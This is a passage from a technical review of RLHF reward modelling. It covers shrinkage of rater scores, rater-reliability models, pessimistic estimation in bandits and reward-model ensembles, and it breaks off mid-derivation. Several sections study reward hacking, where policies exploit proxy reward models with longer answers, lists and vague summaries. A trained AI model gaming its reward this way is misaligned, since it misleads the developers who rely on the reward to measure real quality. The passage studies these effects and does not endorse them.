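In the two failed coherence runs, the reward model's scores were bunched in a narrow range. Raj treats this as a symptom and doesn't claim that it caused the failure. Bunched scores make slopes hard to estimate, and five "raters" are very few for estimating $\tau^2$. In Raj's simulations, having to estimate $\tau^2$ increased the squared error of the slopes by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and about 4% with 100. The failed runs are a reason for caution when there are few raters, but they don't show that the method fails on people.

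Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot to predict the improvement from shrinkage. On four datasets, its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. On MultiPref, where people say on a five-point scale which of two answers they prefer, it predicted an 18.0% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the assumption that differences between raters follow a normal distribution, which suits a 100-point slider better than five ordered categories. Most data for training reward models consist of comparisons like MultiPref's, so the gain on PRISM may not carry over to them.

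### Why the same answer still wins

A rising straight line keeps scores in order. If $\hat r(x_1) > \hat r(x_2)$ and $\alpha_j$ is positive, then

$$\alpha_j\hat r(x_1)+\beta_j > \alpha_j\hat r(x_2)+\beta_j$$

Best-of-N sampling therefore returns the same answer with or without the correction. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. One of the 1,394 shrunken slopes was slightly negative, which would reverse that person's ranking, but it didn't change the result. An answer that scores highest because a few raters happened to like similar ones still ranks first after the correction. Shrinking item scores, by contrast, can change the items' order.

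Averaging over raters doesn't help either. The average of many rising lines also rises, so the corrected scores still rank answers the same way for everybody. But PRISM's participants didn't agree on a ranking. According to Kirk and colleagues, even the most popular model would be the favorite less than half the time if it appeared alongside three others chosen at random. They also simulated having 100 people choose one model for everyone. When the 100 were white Americans rather than a representative group, the US sample as a whole fared at least as well, but its non-white members fared worse. PEBS can account for how strictly or generously these people rate, but not for a preference for a different answer.

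The correction can still affect training, which uses the size of a score as well as its rank. Raj reports that it lowered the Bradley-Terry loss, which reward models are trained to reduce, by 5.7% on held-out pairs. The median change was close to zero, and Raj attributes the average gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when one person compares two answers, so the gain must come from the slopes.

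Raj's evidence on reward hacking is a small experiment with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training a language model on a reward. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model's KL divergence from the reference model reached 1.0. Training on the shrunken reward did not collapse, and a judge's score was 2.16 points higher. Raj describes the experiment in only one sentence, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

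There is also a simpler possible explanation. For a single line with a positive slope, and with $\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty,

$$E[\alpha \hat r + \beta] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = \alpha\left(E[\hat r] - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\right) + \beta$$

The offset drops out of the optimization, and changing the slope has the same effect as changing the strength of the KL penalty. So at the same KL divergence, the best possible model is the same under both rewards. Shrinkage may have helped because slopes differed between raters, or PPO may simply have been more stable with scores on a different scale. Running the uncorrected reward at several penalty strengths would help separate these explanations.

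Raj also used corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from unseen people rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if both answers in a pair belong to the same rater, the uncorrected scores would produce the same labels. The new models should therefore be compared with a model trained on pairs relabeled using the uncorrected scores.

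### Who loses from shrinkage

Compared with the global line, the correction lowered the error for 1,002 people and raised it for 392, or 28.1%. Those 392 are probably people close to the average, for whom the global line was already about right and whose own few ratings add noise. Raj instead interprets the increases as the harm shrinkage does to people with truly extreme ratings. The comparison doesn't support that interpretation, because the global line is what everyone would get under complete shrinkage, and a person far from the average should do better with a partly personal line.

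In a rough calculation that uses Raj's variances and considers only offsets, someone with six ratings loses on average if their true offset is within 6 points of the population mean, as it would be for about 42% of people. With 100 ratings, the limit is 2.2 points and the share is 17%. A figure of 28.1% is therefore unsurprising even if all the method's assumptions hold.

Shrinkage can make predictions worse for unusual people. A line fitted to each rater's ratings alone predicted better than shrinkage for nearly 23% of raters. By the same rough calculation, a separate line is better for someone with six ratings if their true offset is more than 18 points from the mean, which would be true of about 9% of people.

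Statisticians have long known about this drawback of shrinkage. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates it with the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each. Shrinking them toward the group average cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by 72%. But it predicted 0.294 for Roberto Clemente, who led the list with 0.400 and went on to bat 0.346. One remedy in the chapter is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction would be 0.334, and the group would lose only about 10% of the benefit.

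Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, attribute the problem to assuming that true values follow a normal distribution and measuring loss by squared error. Under the normal assumption, the estimate for every player with the same number of attempts moves the same fraction of the way to the average, however exceptional the player is. They recommend a distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme values more plausible in advance. With a Cauchy distribution, the average has less influence on the estimate the further the player's record is from it.

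Raj's weights have the same limitation, because they depend on how precisely a person's line has been measured, not on how unusual it is. Suppose someone's six ratings put their offset 30 points above the mean. PEBS would reduce this to 17, while limiting the correction to one standard error would leave it at 20. The smaller correction is better if the person really is that generous and worse if the ratings were a fluke, but six ratings are too few to tell.

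Shrinkage does more harm when a whole group is unusual. Suppose 50 people from the same community all rate 20 points more strictly than average and give six ratings each. PEBS would treat them as about 11 points stricter on average, overestimating the whole group's ratings by about 9 points. Their 300 ratings together show clearly how strict they are, but PEBS estimates each person's strictness separately. It could instead shrink each person's estimate toward their group's average, much as the textbook chapter describes shrinking estimates toward a regression line.

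Raj found little sign of such groups in PRISM. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable link with people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. But PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leaned toward white, Western and educated people, so these results can't rule out larger differences in communities that PRISM barely reached.

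### When a dissenter looks unreliable

Another family of methods estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the less reliable ones less influence. Most descend from a 1979 method by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. It starts by guessing the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater gets each kind of item wrong and guesses the labels again, using these error rates to weight the votes. It repeats these two steps until the labels settle. Agreement with other raters takes the place of an answer key. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, call this "a popularity contest for labels". They note that the method has done very well in benchmark studies, but advise combining labels this way only when a task is more objective than subjective.

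A recent version learns the raters' reliability together with the reward. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability $c_s$ between −1 and 1 to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(c_s\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

Someone with $c_s = 1$ chooses as the ordinary model predicts, someone with $c_s = 0$ chooses at random, and someone with $c_s = -1$ is "adversarial" and tends to choose the worse option. Like the slope in PEBS, $c_s$ multiplies the reward. But the algorithm re-estimates the rewards each time it updates the reliabilities, and can therefore change which response has the higher reward.

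The reliability model can also count a minority's votes as evidence against what the minority prefers. Suppose 80 of 100 people consistently prefer formal answers and 20 consistently prefer casual ones. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives formal answers an advantage of 1.39, which corresponds to 80% of choices. The reliability model can fit the data better by giving the other 20 people a negative $c_s$, so that their votes for casual answers count as evidence for formal ones. It then treats the 80–20 split as if everyone preferred formal answers.

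The choices alone can't show which group is adversarial, because the model's predictions stay the same if every reward and every reliability changes sign. Identifying the adversarial group requires another assumption, usually that most raters are right. Someone who disagrees with the majority on only some topics gets a lower reliability $c_s$, so their votes count for less on every topic. The model reverses their votes when their choices go against the estimated rewards on balance, with large differences in reward counting most.

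Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, avoid reversal in a related model by assuming that no rater is adversarial. At worst, a consistent dissenter then looks like someone who answers without regard to the question, so their answers have little influence on the result.

Shejole and colleagues tested their algorithm on real tasks with known answers. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, it put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, against 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.59% against 68.04%. The advantage grew when they added many artificial spammers. It is reasonable to reverse the votes of someone who consistently picks the younger face, because those votes are wrong, but a preference for casual answers isn't a mistake. Each face also appeared in about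 55 comparisons, whereas a response in a preference dataset typically appears in one. Shejole and colleagues leave to future work a version that learns from features of the items.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured the harm to minorities by simulating 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and varying the share of items on which the two groups truly disagreed. As that share rose, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods stayed accurate about the majority's view but became less accurate about the minority's.

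Real careless raters, or spammers, also don't behave as these methods assume. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets in which the spammers were known, one on harmful language and one on crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Most spammers answered much like honest people, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Filters that look for unusual or inconsistent answers often removed honest dissenters instead. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters in the two datasets, but removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average label further from the honest raters' average.

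Ivey and colleagues propose estimating a separate correct label for each group and judging raters' reliability by their agreement with their own group. In their simulations, this recovered most of the minority's labels, and the estimated reliabilities tracked the true ones more closely. The method requires knowing who belongs to which group and having enough ratings from each. For a group that made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% needed more than 15. If five raters are chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to the smaller group. On real data, training on the group labels improved predictions of how polite people would find a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

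## Pessimistic maximum likelihood in a bandit model

PEBS adjusts for how strictly people rate, but an answer that scores highest by luck still ranks first. Pessimism can change which answer ranks first. Researchers first studied it for data that record rewards directly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extended it to comparisons.

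The setting is a contextual bandit, in which a system receives a prompt, gives one response and earns a reward that depends on both. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and a language model is one example. The problem is offline, so the system can't collect more comparisons.

### One comparison and one win

Suppose a dataset covers three responses to one prompt. Response B beat response A in 70 of 100 comparisons, and response C beat A in their only comparison. If A's reward is 0, maximum likelihood gives B a reward of log(70/30), or 0.85. C's estimated reward is infinite without a cap. With a cap of 3, it is 3, and a greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, picks C. Yet C would win a single comparison with A 27% of the time even if its true reward were −1.

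A pessimistic policy subtracts a margin from the estimated reward gap between two responses before choosing one. If the responses are about equally good, the standard error of the gap after $m$ comparisons is about $2/\sqrt{m}$, so a 95% margin is about $4/\sqrt{m}$.

| Response | Wins against A | Estimated reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
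| C | 1 of 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

B now ranks first and C last. But if the cap were 5, C's lower bound would be 1 and C would rank first again. A safe margin therefore has to grow with the cap, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' formula.

### The algorithm

For a reward model, the margins have to depend on features. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

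Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. It could come from a language model with its last layer removed. The weights $\theta$ are unknown. Comparison $i$ gives information about them only through the difference $z_i$ between the two responses' features. The data covariance summarizes these differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

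For any direction $u$ in feature space, $u^\top \Sigma u$ is the average squared difference along $u$ between the two responses in a comparison. It is zero if raters never compared two responses that differ along $u$. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood, with a limit $B$ on their overall size. Call the result $\hat\theta$.
2. Build a confidence set of all weights $\theta$ within that limit for which $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2$. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps it finite in directions without any data.
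3. For each policy $\pi$, find the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features of the policy's responses and $v$ is a fixed reference vector, this worst case is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)}$$

4. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$.

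The formula in step 3 is a lower confidence bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true weights lie in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant they don't specify and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the model allows. When one response is far better, almost everyone picks it, so the choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap. As a result, $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest gap, and it is already 22 for a gap of 3.

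The margin the proof requires can be very large. With $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, response B in the example would need about 3,400 comparisons, at the same 70% win rate, before its lower bound rose above A's reward. The theory therefore shows what the margin should depend on, but practical systems need a tighter estimate of uncertainty.

### Why only differences count

Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so the absolute level stays unknown. The reference vector $v$ keeps this harmless uncertainty out of the margin. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first. Without a reference vector, the margin for either response grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With $v$ = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels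 and the margin stays finite. Fixing A's reward at 0 had the same effect in the three-response example.

The choice of $v$ affects the margins but not the ranking by estimated reward. Responses with features close to $v$ get small margins. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) suggests the average features of the reference policy, which is the reference model in the KL penalty. The reference policy then has a margin of zero, so if the true weights lie in the confidence set, the algorithm's choice is at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the data are.

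### What the theorem guarantees

The suboptimality of a policy is the average reward of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)}$$

The square root measures coverage. It is small if the best policy differs from the reference only in ways that raters have often compared. If it stays bounded as the dataset grows, and $\lambda$ is small enough, suboptimality falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving suboptimality takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

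The bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over the confidence set. If the true weights are in that set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least as high as the best policy's worst-case value. The loss therefore can't exceed the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the best policy. Large errors about other responses do no harm as long as they are underestimates.

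A greedy policy lacks this protection. The result also includes a bandit with four responses in which the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, while the pessimistic policy's shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### A lucky win that more data don't correct

The four responses have these features and true rewards:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
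| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare response 1 with response 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and response 2 with response 3 in the remaining one. Response 2 is one point worse than response 3 but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fit gives the first feature a large positive weight, although its true weight is −1. The greedy policy then picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least one point. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove only that the average loss is at least 0.1, but with many comparisons it is about 0.27, because there is a 27% chance of losing a point.

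The pessimistic policy can take response 3 as its reference. No rater saw response 4, but the data cover it because it differs from response 3 in exactly the way that response 1 differs from response 2. Its margin therefore shrinks as $n$ grows, while the margins for responses 1 and 2 stay wide. The algorithm chooses response 3, losing only 0.1, until response 4's margin falls below its small estimated advantage, and then it switches to response 4.

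Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with 10 to 500 comparisons and found that the two policies behaved as the theorem predicts. They ran no experiments with language models.

The greedy policy fails for every $n$ because raters compare responses 2 and 3 only once, however large the dataset is. If they made that comparison 1% of the time, the greedy policy would eventually learn the right weight. Preference datasets fall between these two cases. They grow mostly by adding new responses, each compared once, so common features get more and more data while some combinations of features may stay rare.

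### When plain estimates are enough

Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, present an algorithm that uses no pessimism. To estimate the reward gap between two responses, it converts the observed win rates into reward gaps and combines them, with weights that minimize the variance. It then picks the response with the highest estimate. For large enough $n$, its expected suboptimality is at most

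$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{C\,H}\right)$$

where $H$ measures how hard the problem is. It is large when the best response is only slightly better than another or when the data say little about that gap. This is much faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Chen and Tan prove that the exponent is optimal up to a constant.

The result is consistent with the four-response example. Chen and Tan hold each comparison's share of the data fixed as the dataset grows. But in the example, the crucial comparison's share is $1/n$, so $H$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound never shrinks.

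Chen and Tan also need the data to determine the gap between every two responses to a prompt, at least indirectly through shared features. They prove that when the data don't determine these gaps, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best response, even with unlimited data. Pessimism only ensures that the chosen policy does about as well as the best one that the data cover.

The theoretical case for pessimism is weaker still without an assumption about coverage. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that in the worst case the loss shrinks only with the number of observations of the least-tried option. Andrew Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, cites another of its results, that the greedy rule does as well in this worst case as any rule that adds or subtracts a margin. Pessimism does well when the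 rarely tried options are bad and poorly when one of them is the best, so it suits RLHF if the responses raters see already include good ones.

### Pessimism with a KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues analyze policies that always give the response with the highest score, whereas developers usually train language models with a KL penalty. They suggest that this penalty already provides some pessimism by keeping the model close to responses that the data cover. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that plain estimates can then be enough. With a reference policy $\pi_0$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty has the form

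$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Training can't multiply the probability of any response by more than $e^\eta$, so data from the reference policy cover every policy that training could aim for. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized value, plain estimates need a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Without the penalty, the usual figure is $1/\varepsilon^2$.

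But the guarantee also contains a factor of $e^\eta$, which is about 150 at $\eta = 5$ and 22,000 at $\eta = 10$. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a bound for pessimistic estimates that contains $\eta$ and a measure of coverage, but not $e^\eta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds the same advantage in problems with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the pessimistic guarantee to a penalty that uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

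These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that plain estimates fail under a weak penalty. Liu proves this for one case, in which the number of possible responses grows in proportion to the data, so many responses appear only rarely. If the penalty is weak enough, the plain estimate can lose a constant fraction of the attainable reward, while the pessimistic estimate does not. Liu's example uses observed rewards instead of comparisons, but preference data also contain many responses with a single rating each.

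Xiong and colleagues describe two ways to combine pessimism with the KL penalty. Developers can subtract one margin for the whole policy, as in step 3, which gives a tighter bound because differences from the reference can cancel out across responses. Alternatively, they can subtract a margin from each response's reward and train on the result with PPO, which is easier but more cautious.

### How realistic the assumptions are

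In practice, developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. They leave open how to build a valid confidence set for features that change during training.

A narrow confidence set can be wrong if the features omit something that matters. For example, if the features didn't distinguish real citations from invented ones, the algorithm would give both the same score and the same margin, and more comparisons would shrink the margin without revealing the difference.

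The theorem also assumes that raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, examine raters who distort rewards but preserve their order. In one example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so responses worth 0.2 and 0.4 get average ratings of 0.04 and 0.16 and become harder to tell apart. Pessimistic maximum likelihood on undistorted comparisons then has a better guarantee than lower-bound ranking on distorted ratings. If the distortion is equally strong in both kinds of data, Ji and colleagues find no provable advantage for comparisons. Neither method protects against a bias that reverses the order, as the preference for longer answers can.

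### Raters of unequal reliability

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) relaxes the assumption that all raters are equally reliable. As in the model of Shejole and colleagues, a reliability factor multiplies the reward gap, but here it depends on rater characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The algorithm alternately improves the reward weights and the reliability weights, then computes a confidence interval for each reward. The interval is wider because the reliabilities are also uncertain. For best-of-N sampling, the algorithm returns the answer with the highest lower bound.

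The expected loss of this rule shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best answers. But the proof requires the comparisons to be informative about every direction in feature space. This assumption rules out the gaps in coverage that make pessimism necessary, and under it plain best-of-N would also approach the best answer as $n$ grew. The intervals are also valid only for large samples, so the theorem guarantees little when feedback is sparse.

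Liu, Lu and Sun tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 2,048 features. They then sampled up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with a different, stronger reward model.

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

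The lower bound improved the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. It also did better in 12 of 15 comparisons between versions of best-of-N with additional penalties. However, it did not prevent the scores from declining as the number of answers grew. Both scores in the table peaked at 40 answers and then fell by about 50 points, a pattern that reward hacking would produce.

Estimated reliability was 0.283 higher than in the baseline groups for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.203 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly, and 0.035 lower for those whose religion fell under "other". Liu, Lu and Sun interpret these numbers as differences in rationality, but their model uses one reward for everyone, so a low estimate may only mean that a group has different preferences.

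### Response types that few people produce or rate

Suppose only 1% of comparisons involve a difference in some quality, such as whether an answer draws on a minority's religious tradition. The margin for that quality is then ten times as wide as it would be if every comparison involved it. A pessimistic policy will tend to avoid answers with that quality, even when they are best for the people who ask for them. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee is weak when the data cover the best policy poorly. The theorem still guarantees a result close to that of any well-covered policy, but such a policy may give everyone the majority's usual kind of answer. Choosing the most common feature vector as the reference strengthens this tendency, since typical answers then get the smallest margins.

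Suboptimality is also an average over prompts. If 2% of prompts come from a small group and the policy loses a full point on each of them, these losses add only 0.02 to its suboptimality. A policy can therefore satisfy a strict bound while serving that group badly.

Shared features can help a rare type of response, just as they helped response 4. If raters have often compared concise answers with long ones in English, the model can score a concise answer in Welsh without any Welsh ratings. But this score is reliable only if Welsh speakers value conciseness as much as English speakers do. If they don't, the margin will be too small, because the algorithm counts the English comparisons as evidence about Welsh answers.

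When a question has plenty of ratings, pessimism can't protect a group whose preferences differ from the majority's. In the earlier example of 80 raters who prefer formal answers and 20 who prefer casual ones, formal answers had an advantage of 1.39. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% margin is about 0.05, so even the lowest plausible value favors formal answers.

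## Ensembles of reward models that penalize disagreement

Zhu and colleagues left open how to build a valid confidence set when the whole reward model changes during training. Many developers use an ensemble instead. They train several reward models on the same task, score each response with all of them, and lower the score if the models disagree. When few ratings are relevant to a response, models with different random starting points tend to score it differently, so the spread of their scores can replace the margin.

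### A gold model in place of people

Testing this requires measuring the quality of the selected responses at many stages of optimization, and asking people each time would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

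The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$\text{best-of-N: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gold score using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

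Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's errors weren't simple noise. If a proxy score equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score adds on average

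$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. This is the same kind of fraction as a shrinkage weight, and it is never negative. More optimization would then bring smaller gains than promised, but no losses. The losses must come from errors that are worse for some responses than for others, and they occurred even though every label agreed with the gold model. Shrinking all scores by the same fraction can't correct such errors, but a penalty that varies between responses might.

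This test bed can't detect the gold model's own errors. If the gold model overrates long answers, as many raters do, making answers longer counts as a real improvement.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar test bed to compare three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give the same response:

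$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad \min_i R_i \qquad\qquad \mu - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\mu)^2$$

The mean of the members' scores isn't pessimistic, because one very high score can pull it up. The minimum is high only if every member scores the response highly. The third rule takes the mean and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, on 46,000 prompts. They differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, since human raters typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. These flips imitate careless rating but don't represent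 disagreement between raters who want different things.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model. The gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the gold score under the mean still peaked and then declined, but it did not under the other two rules. Percentage changes in a reward depend on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's final answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's, with flipped labels and $\lambda = 0.5$.

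| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging the reward models accounts for most of the gain in best-of-N sampling, while under PPO the disagreement penalty adds seven or eight points. The disagreement penalty alone didn't fully prevent a decline under PPO, but combining it with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 did. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which made the final result considerably worse.

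The penalty may have helped by limiting how far PPO moved the language model toward responses on which the members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew roughly 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean reward, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size, so they could build ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed or had different ones.

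The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Separate pretraining also made ensembles more useful. When each reward model or ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90.0% for ensembles with separate pretraining. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. With separate pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These more cautious rules had no consistent advantage under reinforcement learning either. One reason caution didn't help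 in best-of-N may be that reward models make fewer extreme errors on 64 candidates than on 12,500.

Ensembles delayed reward hacking but didn't stop it. In a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with shared pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with separate pretraining.

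Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific hacks and found five that ensembles failed to prevent. In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the rated data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

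Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the ensemble members seem to have shared an error that wasn't in the ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

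Combining scores also requires the ensemble members to share a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. A shift in one member's zero can change which member gives the lowest score and how much the members appear to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero.

### One formula for the three rules

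Mean, minimum and variance penalty look like unrelated recipes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat a response's reward $r$ as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ that an ensemble can approximate. Suppose an opponent may replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

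$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve this, let $Z = E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which gives extra weight to low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence shows that

$$E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the opponent's best choice is $Q^*$ and

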